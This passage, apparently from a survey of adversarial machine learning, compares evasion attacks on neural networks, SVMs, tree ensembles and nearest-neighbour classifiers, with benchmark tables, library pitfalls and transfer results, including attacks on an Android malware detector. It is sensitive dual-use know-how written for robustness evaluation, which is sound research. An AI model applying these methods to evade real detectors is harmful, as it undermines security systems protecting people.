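The table shows results for some of the best and worst implementations. The success rate is measured with no limit on the size of the perturbation, so a rate below 100% suggests a problem with the attack or its settings. The numbers of passes are averages over the five networks. The times in seconds are for the slowest network and probably cover one batch of 128 images on a V100 graphics processor. For AdvLib's two Carlini–Wagner attacks, the averages come from the separate results for each network.

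| Norm | Attack and source of the code | Success | Score | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted (inventors) | 100% | 97.6% | 1,213 | 626 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD (inventors) | 100% | 97.5% | 1,530 | 712 |
| ℓ∞ | PGD (AdvLib) | 100% | 93.2% | 1,990 | 282 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD (ART) | 94.5% | 77.5% | 1,541 | 390 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 99.1% | 63.0% | 1,188 | 265 |
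| ℓ∞ | FGSM (TorchAttacks) | 97.6% | 62.9% | 60 | 8 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini–Wagner (ART) | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,961 | 2,314 |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 98.3% | 46.8% | 257 | 64 |
| ℓ2 | DDN (AdvLib) | 100% | 92.9% | 1,996 | 278 |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD (inventors) | 100% | 92.9% | 1,530 | 709 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.6% | 81.8% | 1,826 | 262 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 98.6% | 40.6% | 511 | 21 |

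Success rates alone would give a very different ranking. In ℓ∞, DeepFool succeeds almost as often as Auto-PGD, but with much larger perturbations.

Some attacks with similar scores take very different amounts of time. DDN and Auto-PGD tied in ℓ2, but Auto-PGD took two and a half times as long even though it used fewer passes. In ℓ∞, ART's Carlini–Wagner attack took almost 300 times as long as FGSM and scored slightly lower. On ImageNet in ℓ1, EAD scored 90.7% in 78 seconds, while ALMA scored 92.5% in 359 seconds.

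Much of the difference in running time comes from software. AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD averaged 96.2% in ℓ∞ and took at most 278 seconds, compared with 97.5% and 712 seconds for the inventors' code. AdvLib is probably faster because it is the only one of the libraries that lets a fixed-limit attack use a different ε for each image in a batch, which the search soon requires. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, Auto-PGD and PGD both took 10.0 seconds.

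FGSM uses 60 passes to test 20 limits, with one gradient and two forward passes for each. It always takes the gradient at the original image, so a more careful implementation would compute it once and use about 20 passes. FGSM therefore needs very little computation to score 62.9%, but its perturbations are much larger than necessary.

DDN, which ranks first in ℓ2 on both datasets, and σ-zero, which ranks first in ℓ0, come from the benchmark's own authors. Equal budgets and default settings make favouritism less likely, and σ-zero has a large lead in ℓ0, scoring 98.4% against 85.3% for FMN on CIFAR-10. In ℓ2, the top five attacks on CIFAR-10 all score between 90.8% and 92.9%, so their order could easily change with a different set of networks.

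### How the classifier changes the ranking

Some differences between networks are very large, and the averages don't show them. The next table gives ℓ∞ scores for each CIFAR-10 network and adds the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm attack by Croce and Hein that resembles DeepFool but stays closer to the original image. The Auto-PGD figures are for the inventors' code, and the Carlini–Wagner figures are for AdvLib's implementation.

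| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Masking | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 99.0% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% | 95.9% |
| FMN | 96.9% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 81.1% | 98.7% |
| FAB | 97.7% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 98.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 81.4% | 94.9% |
| FGSM | 56.2% | 84.1% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 60.3% |
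| DeepFool | 67.0% | 79.5% | 27.0% | 0.9% | 59.7% |

FAB beats PGD on four of the five networks but almost completely fails on the gradient-masking network. It averages 97.8% on the other four, compared with 96.1% for PGD, but only 78.3% across all five. FAB and DeepFool both use the gradient to estimate how far away the boundary is, and a misleading gradient makes that estimate wrong. Auto-PGD only needs a direction in which the loss rises, and it is the only attack in the table that scores above 90% on every network.

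FGSM does best on the certified network, where it scores higher than FMN while using about 3% as many passes. The certified training may have left the network close to linear around each image, which would suit a single-step attack, but Cinà and colleagues did not test this.

### The same attack in different libraries

A popular library's version of an attack may be much weaker than the one its inventors published. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues report a drop from 90.9% with the inventors' code for Auto-PGD to 26% with ART. The 90.9% is for a variant designed for ℓ1, and AdvLib's version of the ordinary attack averaged about 81%, so the like-for-like gap is smaller but still very large.

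ART's version of Auto-PGD scored low, reportedly because of a default setting. It restarts the attack five times at each ε, while the other two versions run it once. The restarts use up the allowed passes before the search has tried enough values of ε. They might help someone testing a single ε with no cap on passes, so the low score does not mean that ART's code is wrong.

On ImageNet, the inventors' version of Auto-PGD did badly, scoring 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for AdvLib's version. The inventors' code uses the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses the DLR loss, but Cinà and colleagues did not test whether the loss accounts for the whole gap.

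Other problems waste passes or stop the attack altogether. Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately when they only need the gradient of the difference. ART's ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack made about three backward passes for every forward pass on the undefended network and scored 84.8%, while AdvLib's made one and scored 96.0%. Cinà and colleagues also describe three crashes:

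- The original code for the Brendel & Bethge attack stops if any image in the batch still has the correct label after initialisation.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN fails when it projects the perturbation.

A silent failure is more dangerous for an evaluator than a crash. When TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD ran on batches of 128 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes. On the undefended network, it counted as successes only the 5.2% of images that the network already misclassified. It worked normally on one image at a time. An evaluator who saw only the robust accuracy of 94.8% might have concluded that the network was extremely robust.

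This case also shows a problem with AttackBench's scores. An attack that fools the network on no new images should by definition score zero, but this one has a published ℓ∞ score of 66.0%. Several other implementations with very low success rates also score above 50%. The problem does not affect the leading attacks, which succeed on nearly every image, but a low-ranked attack's score is reliable only if its success rate is also high.

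### Is the cap fair to Carlini–Wagner?

Most implementations of Carlini–Wagner take 10,000 steps by default and repeat them for several values of c. Cinà and colleagues changed the defaults for this attack only, so that the whole search would fit within 2,000 passes. The full ℓ2 search that Rony and colleagues timed on CIFAR-10 used about 36 times as many gradients as this cap allows.

The cap seems to do little harm on two of the networks in ℓ2, the norm for which Carlini and Wagner first designed the attack. AdvLib's version scored 96.0% on the undefended network and 94.4% on the extra-data one, about two points below DDN on each. On the certified network it scored only 58.2%, against DDN's 88.7%, and more passes might have narrowed that gap. But even with the full search, the attack doesn't always beat DDN, which found slightly smaller perturbations in Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test.

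The cap does more harm in ℓ∞, where the attack lowers a threshold by 10% at a time and solves a new problem after each reduction. If the threshold starts at 1, it takes about 52 reductions to reach 0.004, roughly the largest distance on the calibrated network. A budget of 1,000 gradients leaves fewer than 20 for each reduction. This probably explains why AdvLib's version scored 0.6% on that network but 94.9% on the extra-data network, where the distances are far larger and so require fewer reductions.

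The cap is therefore a fair test of what an attack can do with 2,000 passes, which is what most evaluators need to know. However, results under the cap don't show how strong Carlini–Wagner can be at its best, and the attack's ℓ∞ score is an especially poor guide to that.

### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

AttackBench takes each attack as a finished product. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took the well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces. They allowed:

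- four losses, including cross-entropy, DLR and the Carlini–Wagner loss
- three ways of deciding which features to change: the rule from the saliency map attack, the one from DeepFool, or neither
- three norms: ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞
- a random start or none
- Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable or ordinary clipping
- four optimisers.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

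Sheatsley and colleagues also counted computing time in the attacker's budget, which they defined as the size of the perturbation plus θ times the computing time. θ sets how much the attacker cares about speed. Suppose one attack needs a perturbation of 0.24 and 0.1 units of time, and another needs 0.12 and 0.5. The slower attack uses less of the budget when θ is below 0.3, and the faster one uses less when θ is above that. The researchers tried a range of θ values up to 2 because there is no natural way to convert between perturbation size and time, and the times depend on the hardware.

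On MNIST, every attack ran for 1,000 steps, and its score was the smallest normalised perturbation budget that brought the network's accuracy below 1%. None of the well-known attacks came first among the 192 tested in each norm.

| Norm | Best attack's budget | Rank and budget of well-known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0.10 | Saliency map attack: 30th, 0.17 |
| ℓ2 | 0.12 | Carlini–Wagner: 69th, 0.24 |
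| ℓ∞ | 0.22 | Auto-PGD with DLR: 17th, 0.24; basic iterative method: 40th, 0.28; PGD: 49th, 0.29 |

The ℓ∞ differences are small, and the attack that ranked best of 192 on one dataset probably did so partly by luck. The ℓ2 ranking also shows that a single threshold can be very misleading. DeepFool and FAB count as failures because neither got the network's accuracy below 1%, though both reduced it very sharply with tiny perturbations. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore prefer to compare whole curves, as AttackBench does.

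Some parts of an attack help in one norm and hurt in another. A random start is standard in ℓ∞ PGD, but in ℓ0 attacks it changes so many features that it uses up most of the perturbation budget. The tanh change of variables made ℓ∞ attacks worse, although Carlini and Wagner had found it useful in their ℓ2 attack.

The full study tests ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and four tabular datasets (one of phishing websites, one of malware and two of network traffic). Sheatsley and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks can change substantially with the dataset, the norm, the value of θ and whether the network is adversarially trained. None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. AttackBench's rankings come only from image networks, so they are a poor guide to choosing an attack on, say, a malware detector.

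### AutoAttack's fixed pipeline

If no attack is best everywhere, an evaluator can run several and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, does this with four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, run separately for each of the most likely wrong classes.
3. FAB, also run for one wrong class at a time.
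4. The Square attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses the network's scores instead of its gradient.

AutoAttack runs a series of attacks with preset settings, and the user chooses only the norm and ε. Each attack runs only on the images that all the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples. AutoAttack has become the usual standard for testing defended image networks because RobustBench uses it for its rankings.

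The computation AutoAttack uses therefore depends on the classifier. Scionis and colleagues counted its passes on 30 defended networks. Their counts are close to 200 passes per image plus 96 for every percentage point of robust accuracy, so nearly all the computation goes into images on which every attack fails. In ℓ∞, a network with no robust accuracy took 195 passes per image, while one with 67.8% took 6,691.

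*Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, tests which of the four attacks are worth running by adding them one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. The table shows the ℓ∞ results at ε = 8/255 for the two networks that also appear in AttackBench as "extra data" and "masking". The success rates appear to include images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| Attacks run so far | Extra data: success, passes, time | Masking: success, passes, time |
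|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 28.6%, 196, 74 s | 64.3%, 142, 22 s |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2%, 1,440, 556 s | 75.6%, 629, 193 s |
| + FAB | 32.2%, 3,290, 1,258 s | 75.6%, 1,267, 359 s |
| + Square | 32.2%, 6,683, 2,449 s | 86.5%, 1,818, 672 s |

On the extra-data network, the last two attacks, FAB and Square, used 78% of the passes and found no new adversarial examples. On the other two adversarially trained networks, FAB added at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate and Square added nothing. Random starts and averaging the gradient over random transformations changed the full pipeline's success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points on these three networks.

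The masking network is the exception, since Square raised the success rate there by 10.9 points. FAB found nothing new on that network, so leaving it out would not have changed which images Square received. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two versions of Auto-PGD on ordinary defended networks and keeping the full pipeline for networks that may mask their gradients. But evaluators do not always know which networks those are, and some defenders have masked gradients by accident. Running Square on a small sample would check for masking with little computation, because a gain of 11 points would probably be visible with 100 images.

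Tests on four networks and one dataset are not enough to justify dropping FAB. The experiment also measured only what each attack adds after the earlier ones have run, so it does not show how well FAB or Square would perform alone.

### Choosing attacks to fit a budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues choose the combination of attacks automatically. They choose from seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN, σ-zero and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε as it runs. Each attack can target any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and all except DDN and ALMA can restart from up to five random points. A single run uses at most 1,000 passes.

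A greedy algorithm divides the total budget among these runs:

1. Start with no passes for any run.
2. For every run, consider raising its allowance to each larger multiple of 100 passes.
3. Calculate how much each change would raise the combined optimality score, and divide the gain by the number of extra passes.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per pass.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out or no change helps.

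Suppose 200 passes of a new attack would add 3 points to the score, while 600 more passes of an attack already in use would add 4. The algorithm picks the new attack because it gains 1.5 points per 100 passes, compared with about 0.7 for the old one.

Scionis and colleagues stopped the algorithm at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger combination of attacks contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue if the result is unclear. In ℓ∞, the smallest combination uses 800 passes for FMN and 3,200 for the new Auto-PGD. None of the ℓ2 combinations includes DDN, although it ranked first in that norm in AttackBench. The algorithm favors attacks that succeed where the others do badly, so an attack that is good on average may add little to the combination.

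They built the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table compares the combinations with AutoAttack on those 13. AutoAttack's average scores come from the published figures for each network. The last column is the robust accuracy measured with 12,000 passes minus AutoAttack's at the standard ε, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

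| Norm | AutoAttack's score | Score with 4,000 passes | Score with 12,000 passes | Matched or beat AutoAttack's score, 12,000 passes | Robust accuracy at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 networks | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 networks | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 networks | 0.2 points higher |

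Many of these gaps are tiny. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per network, so AutoAttack's 0.2-point lead in ℓ∞ amounts to two images. The new combinations' 0.3-point lead in the ℓ∞ score may be partly an artefact. AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve is below these lines, they make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

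The ℓ2 result is more convincing. At the standard ε, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, even with only 4,000 passes. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the 12,000-pass combination measured 15.5%.

At a single ε in ℓ∞, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the 13 networks and was slightly stronger on average than the 12,000-pass combination. But the new combinations need much less computation to produce the whole curve across values of ε, because AutoAttack has to start again for every ε.

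The stated budgets exclude the computation used to choose the combinations. Scionis and colleagues first had to run the entire pool on the 17 networks, which in ℓ∞ takes roughly 60,000 passes per image if every attack uses all its restarts and target classes. Other evaluators can reuse the combinations without repeating this step, and the scores on the 13 new networks were within 0.4 points of those on the original 17.

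The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that its results are not faithful for defences that mask their gradients. On AttackBench's masking network, for instance, Square found adversarial examples for about one image in nine after both versions of Auto-PGD and FAB had failed.

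## Experiments on support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours

Every classifier in those benchmarks is a neural network, and most of the attacks use its gradient. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no useful gradient, but an attacker can still work directly from their structure, or make adversarial examples on another model and rely on them to transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tried both methods in *Transferability in Machine Learning*.

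### Attacks on each type of classifier

A linear SVM with two classes labels an input according to which side of a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, it lies on. As in DeepFool's linear case, the shortest way across follows the direction of the weights. For the ten MNIST digits, one SVM separates each digit from the other nine, and the digit with the highest score becomes the label. To attack an image of digit k, Papernot and colleagues moved it a distance ε against the weights of that digit's SVM:

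x′ = x − ε · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂.

A linear SVM's weights are the same for every input, so the attack needs no search and almost no computation. It doesn't always find the smallest change that causes an error, because it lowers the correct digit's score without trying to raise any other. Many SVMs use a kernel, such as the radial basis function (RBF), which allows a curved boundary. Their scores still have gradients, so an attacker can follow these in repeated steps, as with a neural network.

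Trees need a different method. Take a tree that labels an image A or B from two pixels:

1. If pixel 1 is above 0.6, the label is B.
2. Otherwise, the label is B if pixel 2 is above 0.3 and A if it is not.

An image with pixel values of 0.5 and 0.1 gets the label A. The attack starts from the leaf that the image reaches, goes back one test and looks for a leaf with a different label on the other branch. If there is none, it goes back another test. In this tree, the other branch of the second test has the label B, so the attacker raises pixel 2 from 0.1 to just above 0.3.

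Raising pixel 1 from 0.5 to just above 0.6 would have been only half as large a change, but the search stops before it returns to that test. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation can instead measure the distance to every leaf labelled B. This is quick for a single tree because each leaf covers a simple box of inputs.

For nearest neighbours, Papernot and colleagues set k to 1 and replaced the classifier with a smoothed version that weights every training example by e^(−d²), where d is the example's distance from the input. Suppose there are only two training examples, a cat at a squared distance of 1 and a dog at a squared distance of 2. The original classifier outputs cat. The smoothed version gives the two examples weights of 0.368 and 0.135, or 73% for cat and 27% for dog. These percentages change gradually as the input changes, so the attacker can run FGSM on the smoothed version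 and then check whether the original classifier also misclassifies the result.

### The 2016 transfer experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples transfer between a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, all trained on MNIST. They first tested transfer between models of the same type, splitting the training set into five separate parts of 10,000 images and training one model of each type on each part. They then made 10,000 adversarial examples for each of the 25 models. They tuned the attacks so that each model misclassified nearly all the examples made for it, which required an ε of 0.3 for FGSM.

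Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with more than 94% of adversarial examples transferring between any two models. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. The SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted each other's examples better, though all were vulnerable to some extent.

To test transfer between types of classifier, they trained one model of each type on all 50,000 training images and added an ensemble that outputs the majority label of the five. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of examples depending on which model they were made on. The neural network was the least vulnerable, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%, though the upper figure may come from examples made on the network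 itself, which the results include. Voting gave only partial protection, as the ensemble misclassified 44.14% of the examples made on logistic regression.

Logistic regression was a better surrogate than the neural network for every target except the neural network itself. It also takes much less computation to train. Papernot and colleagues later used it against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

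The comparison used smaller perturbations for decision trees than for the other four types. Papernot and colleagues adjusted the other attacks to an average ℓ1 perturbation of about 11.5%, apparently as a share of the largest possible total change. The tree attack has no setting for perturbation size, and its perturbations averaged only 1.05%. We expect perturbations one-eleventh the size to transfer less often from any model, so the results don't show whether trees make poor surrogates. The 0.82% is probably for these tree-made examples. It is close to the error rate of an ordinary convolutional network on unaltered MNIST digits, so the attack may have had no effect.

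The other perturbations were very large. FGSM could change every pixel by 0.25, and the SVM step had an ℓ2 length of 5 before any clipping. By comparison, the full Carlini–Wagner search fooled an undefended MNIST network with perturbations whose ℓ2 length averaged 1.40. We can't infer from high transfer rates at this size how often a barely visible change would transfer.

The transfer rate also depends on which examples are counted. Because the perturbation sizes were matched, some examples may not have fooled even the surrogate, the model they were made on. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exclude these failures. They define the fooling rate as, of the examples that fool the surrogate, the share that also fool the target. If 60 of 100 examples fool the surrogate and 30 of those also fool the target, the fooling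 rate is 50%, while dividing by all 100 would give 30%. Papernot and colleagues appear to count all the examples, including images that the target would have misclassified anyway.

Finally, even very simple classifiers are fairly accurate on MNIST, so the percentages may not apply to other data. The experiment is still good evidence that adversarial examples can transfer between quite different techniques.

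### What makes a good surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offered an explanation for such differences. Suppose an attacker takes an ℓ2 step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient. As long as the target is close to linear, its loss rises by about

ε · cos θ · ‖g‖₂,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With full access to the target, the attacker could follow g itself, which makes cos θ equal to 1. Transfer therefore works well when the target's gradient is large and the surrogate's gradient points in nearly the same direction.

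For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 0.9, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation was 0.39. If the attacker has only a surrogate with weights (1, −2, 1), the cosine between the two weight vectors is 4.5/(2.29 × 2.45), or about 0.80. A step along the surrogate's weights must then have length 0.39/0.80, or about 0.49, to change the target's label. An attack with ε = 0.45 would therefore succeed with full access to the target but fail when transferred from the surrogate.

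Demontis and colleagues add a third factor: how much the surrogate's loss varies across training samples of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, an attacker may find a point where the loss is high only because of the particular training sample, and the target probably won't misclassify that point.

Both the gradient's size and this variability depend on the model's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data. Designers usually control complexity by penalising large weights. Demontis and colleagues trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), neural networks and random forests. The task was to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. Surrogates and targets had separate training sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker sent no queries to the target.

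For all five techniques open to gradient attacks, examples from the low-complexity surrogate transferred better than those from the high-complexity one, and the difference was statistically significant over ten repetitions. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images, did about as well. As targets, however, the low-complexity versions were harder to fool because their gradients were smaller. A simple model therefore suits an attacker building a surrogate, and also a defender, provided it is still accurate enough.

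Gradient alignment also correlated with how well attacks transferred, but an attacker cannot measure it without access to the target. The other two measures are only comparable between models trained with the same technique, so they can't explain, for example, why logistic regression was a better surrogate than a neural network in 2016.

Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, were tested only as targets. They misclassified examples made on most of the other models, even at small ℓ2 limits. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that labelled an image 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Training places a threshold between values that occur in the data, so if a pixel is black in nearly every 9, the threshold may be very close to black. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely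 to cross a threshold in each tree.

The forests did much better on Drebin, a collection of Android apps where each feature records whether an app has some property, such as a particular permission. Demontis and colleagues attacked 1,000 malicious apps with an ℓ1 limit of up to 30 features. They allowed the attacker only to add features, since removing one might stop the malware from working. They suggest that the forests did better because so few changes are unlikely to affect every tree.

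The forests might still be vulnerable to a direct attack. All the examples came from other models, so the attacker chose the 30 features without looking at the trees. Someone with access to a forest could pick the features it relies on most.

### Exact and fast attacks on tree ensembles

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had already shown how to attack a whole ensemble directly. They studied random forests and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In both, each tree outputs a number, and the sign of the sum determines the label.

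Finding an input that a tree ensemble gives a chosen label is NP-complete. The proof converts a 3SAT formula into trees, one for each clause. If the formula has 13 clauses, each tree outputs 1 when its clause is true and −13 when it is false. The outputs add up to 13 if every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise, so the attacker can reach a positive total only by finding values that satisfy the whole formula.

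Their exact attack uses a general-purpose solver to minimise the perturbation. Each distinct test in the ensemble becomes a yes-or-no variable, and further variables record which leaf is active in each tree. The constraints keep the tests and leaves consistent and require the total to have the wrong sign.

Kantchelian and colleagues also devised a faster, approximate attack for ℓ0. It repeatedly changes the one feature that moves the ensemble's total furthest towards the other label, until the label changes. To find that feature, the attack goes through each tree once and records every leaf that changing a single feature could reach, which is much quicker than rerunning the whole ensemble for every possible change.

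Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers that distinguish 2s from 6s in MNIST, using 100 test images that all seven labelled correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of ordinary test images, but they could be fooled with the smallest perturbations in all four norms. An RBF SVM appeared to be the hardest to attack. However, the researchers used an exact solver on the trees and linear models but only heuristic attacks on the RBF SVM and the neural network, so they may have overestimated the perturbations needed to fool those two. The trees' low ranking isn't just a result of the stronger attack, because they also ranked below the linear models, which were attacked with an exact solver too.

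They then tried adversarial training on the boosted trees, using the fast attack to generate more than 11 million examples with up to 28 altered pixels each. This made the trees more robust than the RBF SVM in ℓ0. It also made the exact attack far slower, and the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. But in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the new trees could be fooled by smaller perturbations than the original ones, so the longer solving time did not reliably indicate greater robustness.

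Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, found a much faster way to attack large ensembles in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ensemble's output stays constant as long as the input remains in the same leaf of every tree. Their leaf-tuple attack therefore searches over combinations of leaves:

1. Start from a random input that the ensemble misclassifies, and move it towards the original until it is close to the boundary.
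2. List the leaf that the input reaches in each tree.
3. Consider every combination that differs in one tree's leaf and that some real input can produce.
4. Among those that still give a wrong label, move to the one closest to the original.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no change brings the input closer.

Zhang and colleagues ran this search from 20 random starting points and kept the best result. On an MNIST ensemble of 400 trees, a search lasted about 159 rounds and checked about 368 combinations per round. Checking all the combinations in a round took roughly as much computation as one ordinary prediction. Attacks that see only the final label often need hundreds of predictions per round.

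The table gives the average ℓ∞ perturbation for boosted trees, followed by the time per input. All features are on a scale from 0 to 1. Cube is an earlier attack that makes random changes to a few features at a time. The averages cover up to 500 test inputs, but the solver attacked only 50 where it was slowest.

| Dataset | Cube | Leaf-tuple attack | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.530, 0.23 s | 0.235, 0.001 s | 0.222, 0.013 s |
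| Diabetes | 0.080, 0.24 s | 0.059, 0.002 s | 0.056, 0.084 s |
| Forest cover type | 0.036, 0.96 s | 0.032, 0.038 s | 0.028, 10 min |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.005, 0.86 s | 0.004, 0.036 s | 0.004, 52 min |
| MNIST | 0.056, 4.4 s | 0.029, 0.24 s | 0.014, 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.038, 5.5 s | 0.028, 0.37 s | 0.013, 15 min |

On the two small medical datasets, the solver takes less than a tenth of a second, so there is little reason to use an approximation. On the forest data, the leaf-tuple attack found perturbations within 14% of the true minimum in about a sixteen-thousandth of the solver's time. On the two image datasets, its perturbations were about twice as large as necessary. The attack starts from a misclassified input and keeps it misclassified throughout, so its success rate is always 100% and only the distance is informative.

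Random forests were easier. The leaf-tuple attack matched the exact ℓ2 minimum to three decimal places on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the forest data. It took less than 0.1 seconds per input, while the solver took 5 to 30 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked boosted trees trained to resist adversarial examples. On MNIST, this training raised the minimum ℓ∞ perturbation from 0.014 to 0.270 and the solver's time from about 6 minutes to 20. The leaf-tuple attack still took 0.23 seconds, and its perturbations were only 7% larger than the minimum. On HIGGS, the minimum rose from 0.004 to 0.009. On the ijcnn dataset, it fell from 0.031 to 0.022, though the two averages cover different numbers of inputs.

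In tabular data, these distances measure only part of the attacker's difficulty. A patient's age and a blood test result can't vary independently the way two pixels can, and the attacker may be unable to change some features. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver can handle some such rules as extra constraints, for example that exactly one of several yes-or-no features is true.

### Minimum-norm attacks on nearest neighbours

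Nearest neighbours with k = 1 is one of the few nonlinear classifiers for which an attacker can find, in polynomial time, the smallest change that causes an error. Finding it is difficult because the shortest path to an error usually doesn't lead straight towards a training example. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), its nearest neighbour is a cat at (0, 1), and the nearest dog is at (2, 1). The boundary is the vertical line halfway between the cat and the dog. The closest point on it is (1, 0), at a distance of 1, whereas moving straight towards the dog crosses it at (1, 0.5), at a distance of 1.12.

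*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) proposed two simple attacks, which move an input either straight towards examples of other classes or towards the average image of another class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the first can give perturbations many times larger than necessary.

For each training example of another class, their own attack finds the smallest perturbation that brings the input closer to that example than to any example of the correct class. Each of these distance conditions keeps the input on one side of a flat boundary, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, which a solver can solve exactly in polynomial time. The smallest perturbation across all the examples is the true minimum.

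For each MNIST test image, about 54,000 training examples belong to other classes, so solving a program for each one would take far too long. Wang and colleagues start with the closest examples and use a quick lower bound to discard any that can't improve on the best perturbation found so far. On average, they solved only 2.5 programs per image.

They compared the methods on 100 correctly classified MNIST images with k = 1. Every attack succeeded on every image.

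| Attack | Average ℓ2 length | Time for 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the average of another class | 4.56 | 41 s |
| Straight towards a nearby example | 1.85 | 145 s |
| Gradient attack on the smoothed rule | 1.62 | 164 s |
| Quadratic program for the closest example only | 1.53 | 44 s |
| Exact attack | 1.49 | 178 s |

The smoothed attack, which follows the 2016 approach, gave perturbations about 8% larger than necessary and saved hardly any time. Solving a single quadratic program gave smaller perturbations and saved more time.

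Exact attacks become impractical for larger k. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that a k-nearest-neighbour classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each possible set of k nearest neighbours. With 2,000 training examples, there are 2,000 possible sets for k = 1, about 1.3 billion for k = 3 and about 265 trillion for k = 5. Many of these sets may not correspond to any real input, but there are still far too many to check.

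Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, return to gradient-based attacks. They pick a few training examples from the correct class and a few from another, then minimise a penalty that falls to zero once the input is far enough from the first group and close enough to the second. As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, a constant c balances this penalty against the size of the perturbation. The relevant neighbours change as the input moves, so the attack chooses them again every 20 steps.

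The next table compares it with Yang and colleagues' attack, which searches the regions one by one. Both attacks target a classifier that separates 3s from 5s, with 2,000 training images. The distances are averages over 200 test images, and the times are totals for 100 images.

| k | Region search, exact | Region search, 50 nearby regions | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48, 30 hours | 2.48, 2 hours | 2.75, 5 min |
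| 3 | not feasible | 2.99, 11 hours | 2.97, 5 min |
| 5 | not feasible | 3.25, 44 hours | 3.09, 5 min |

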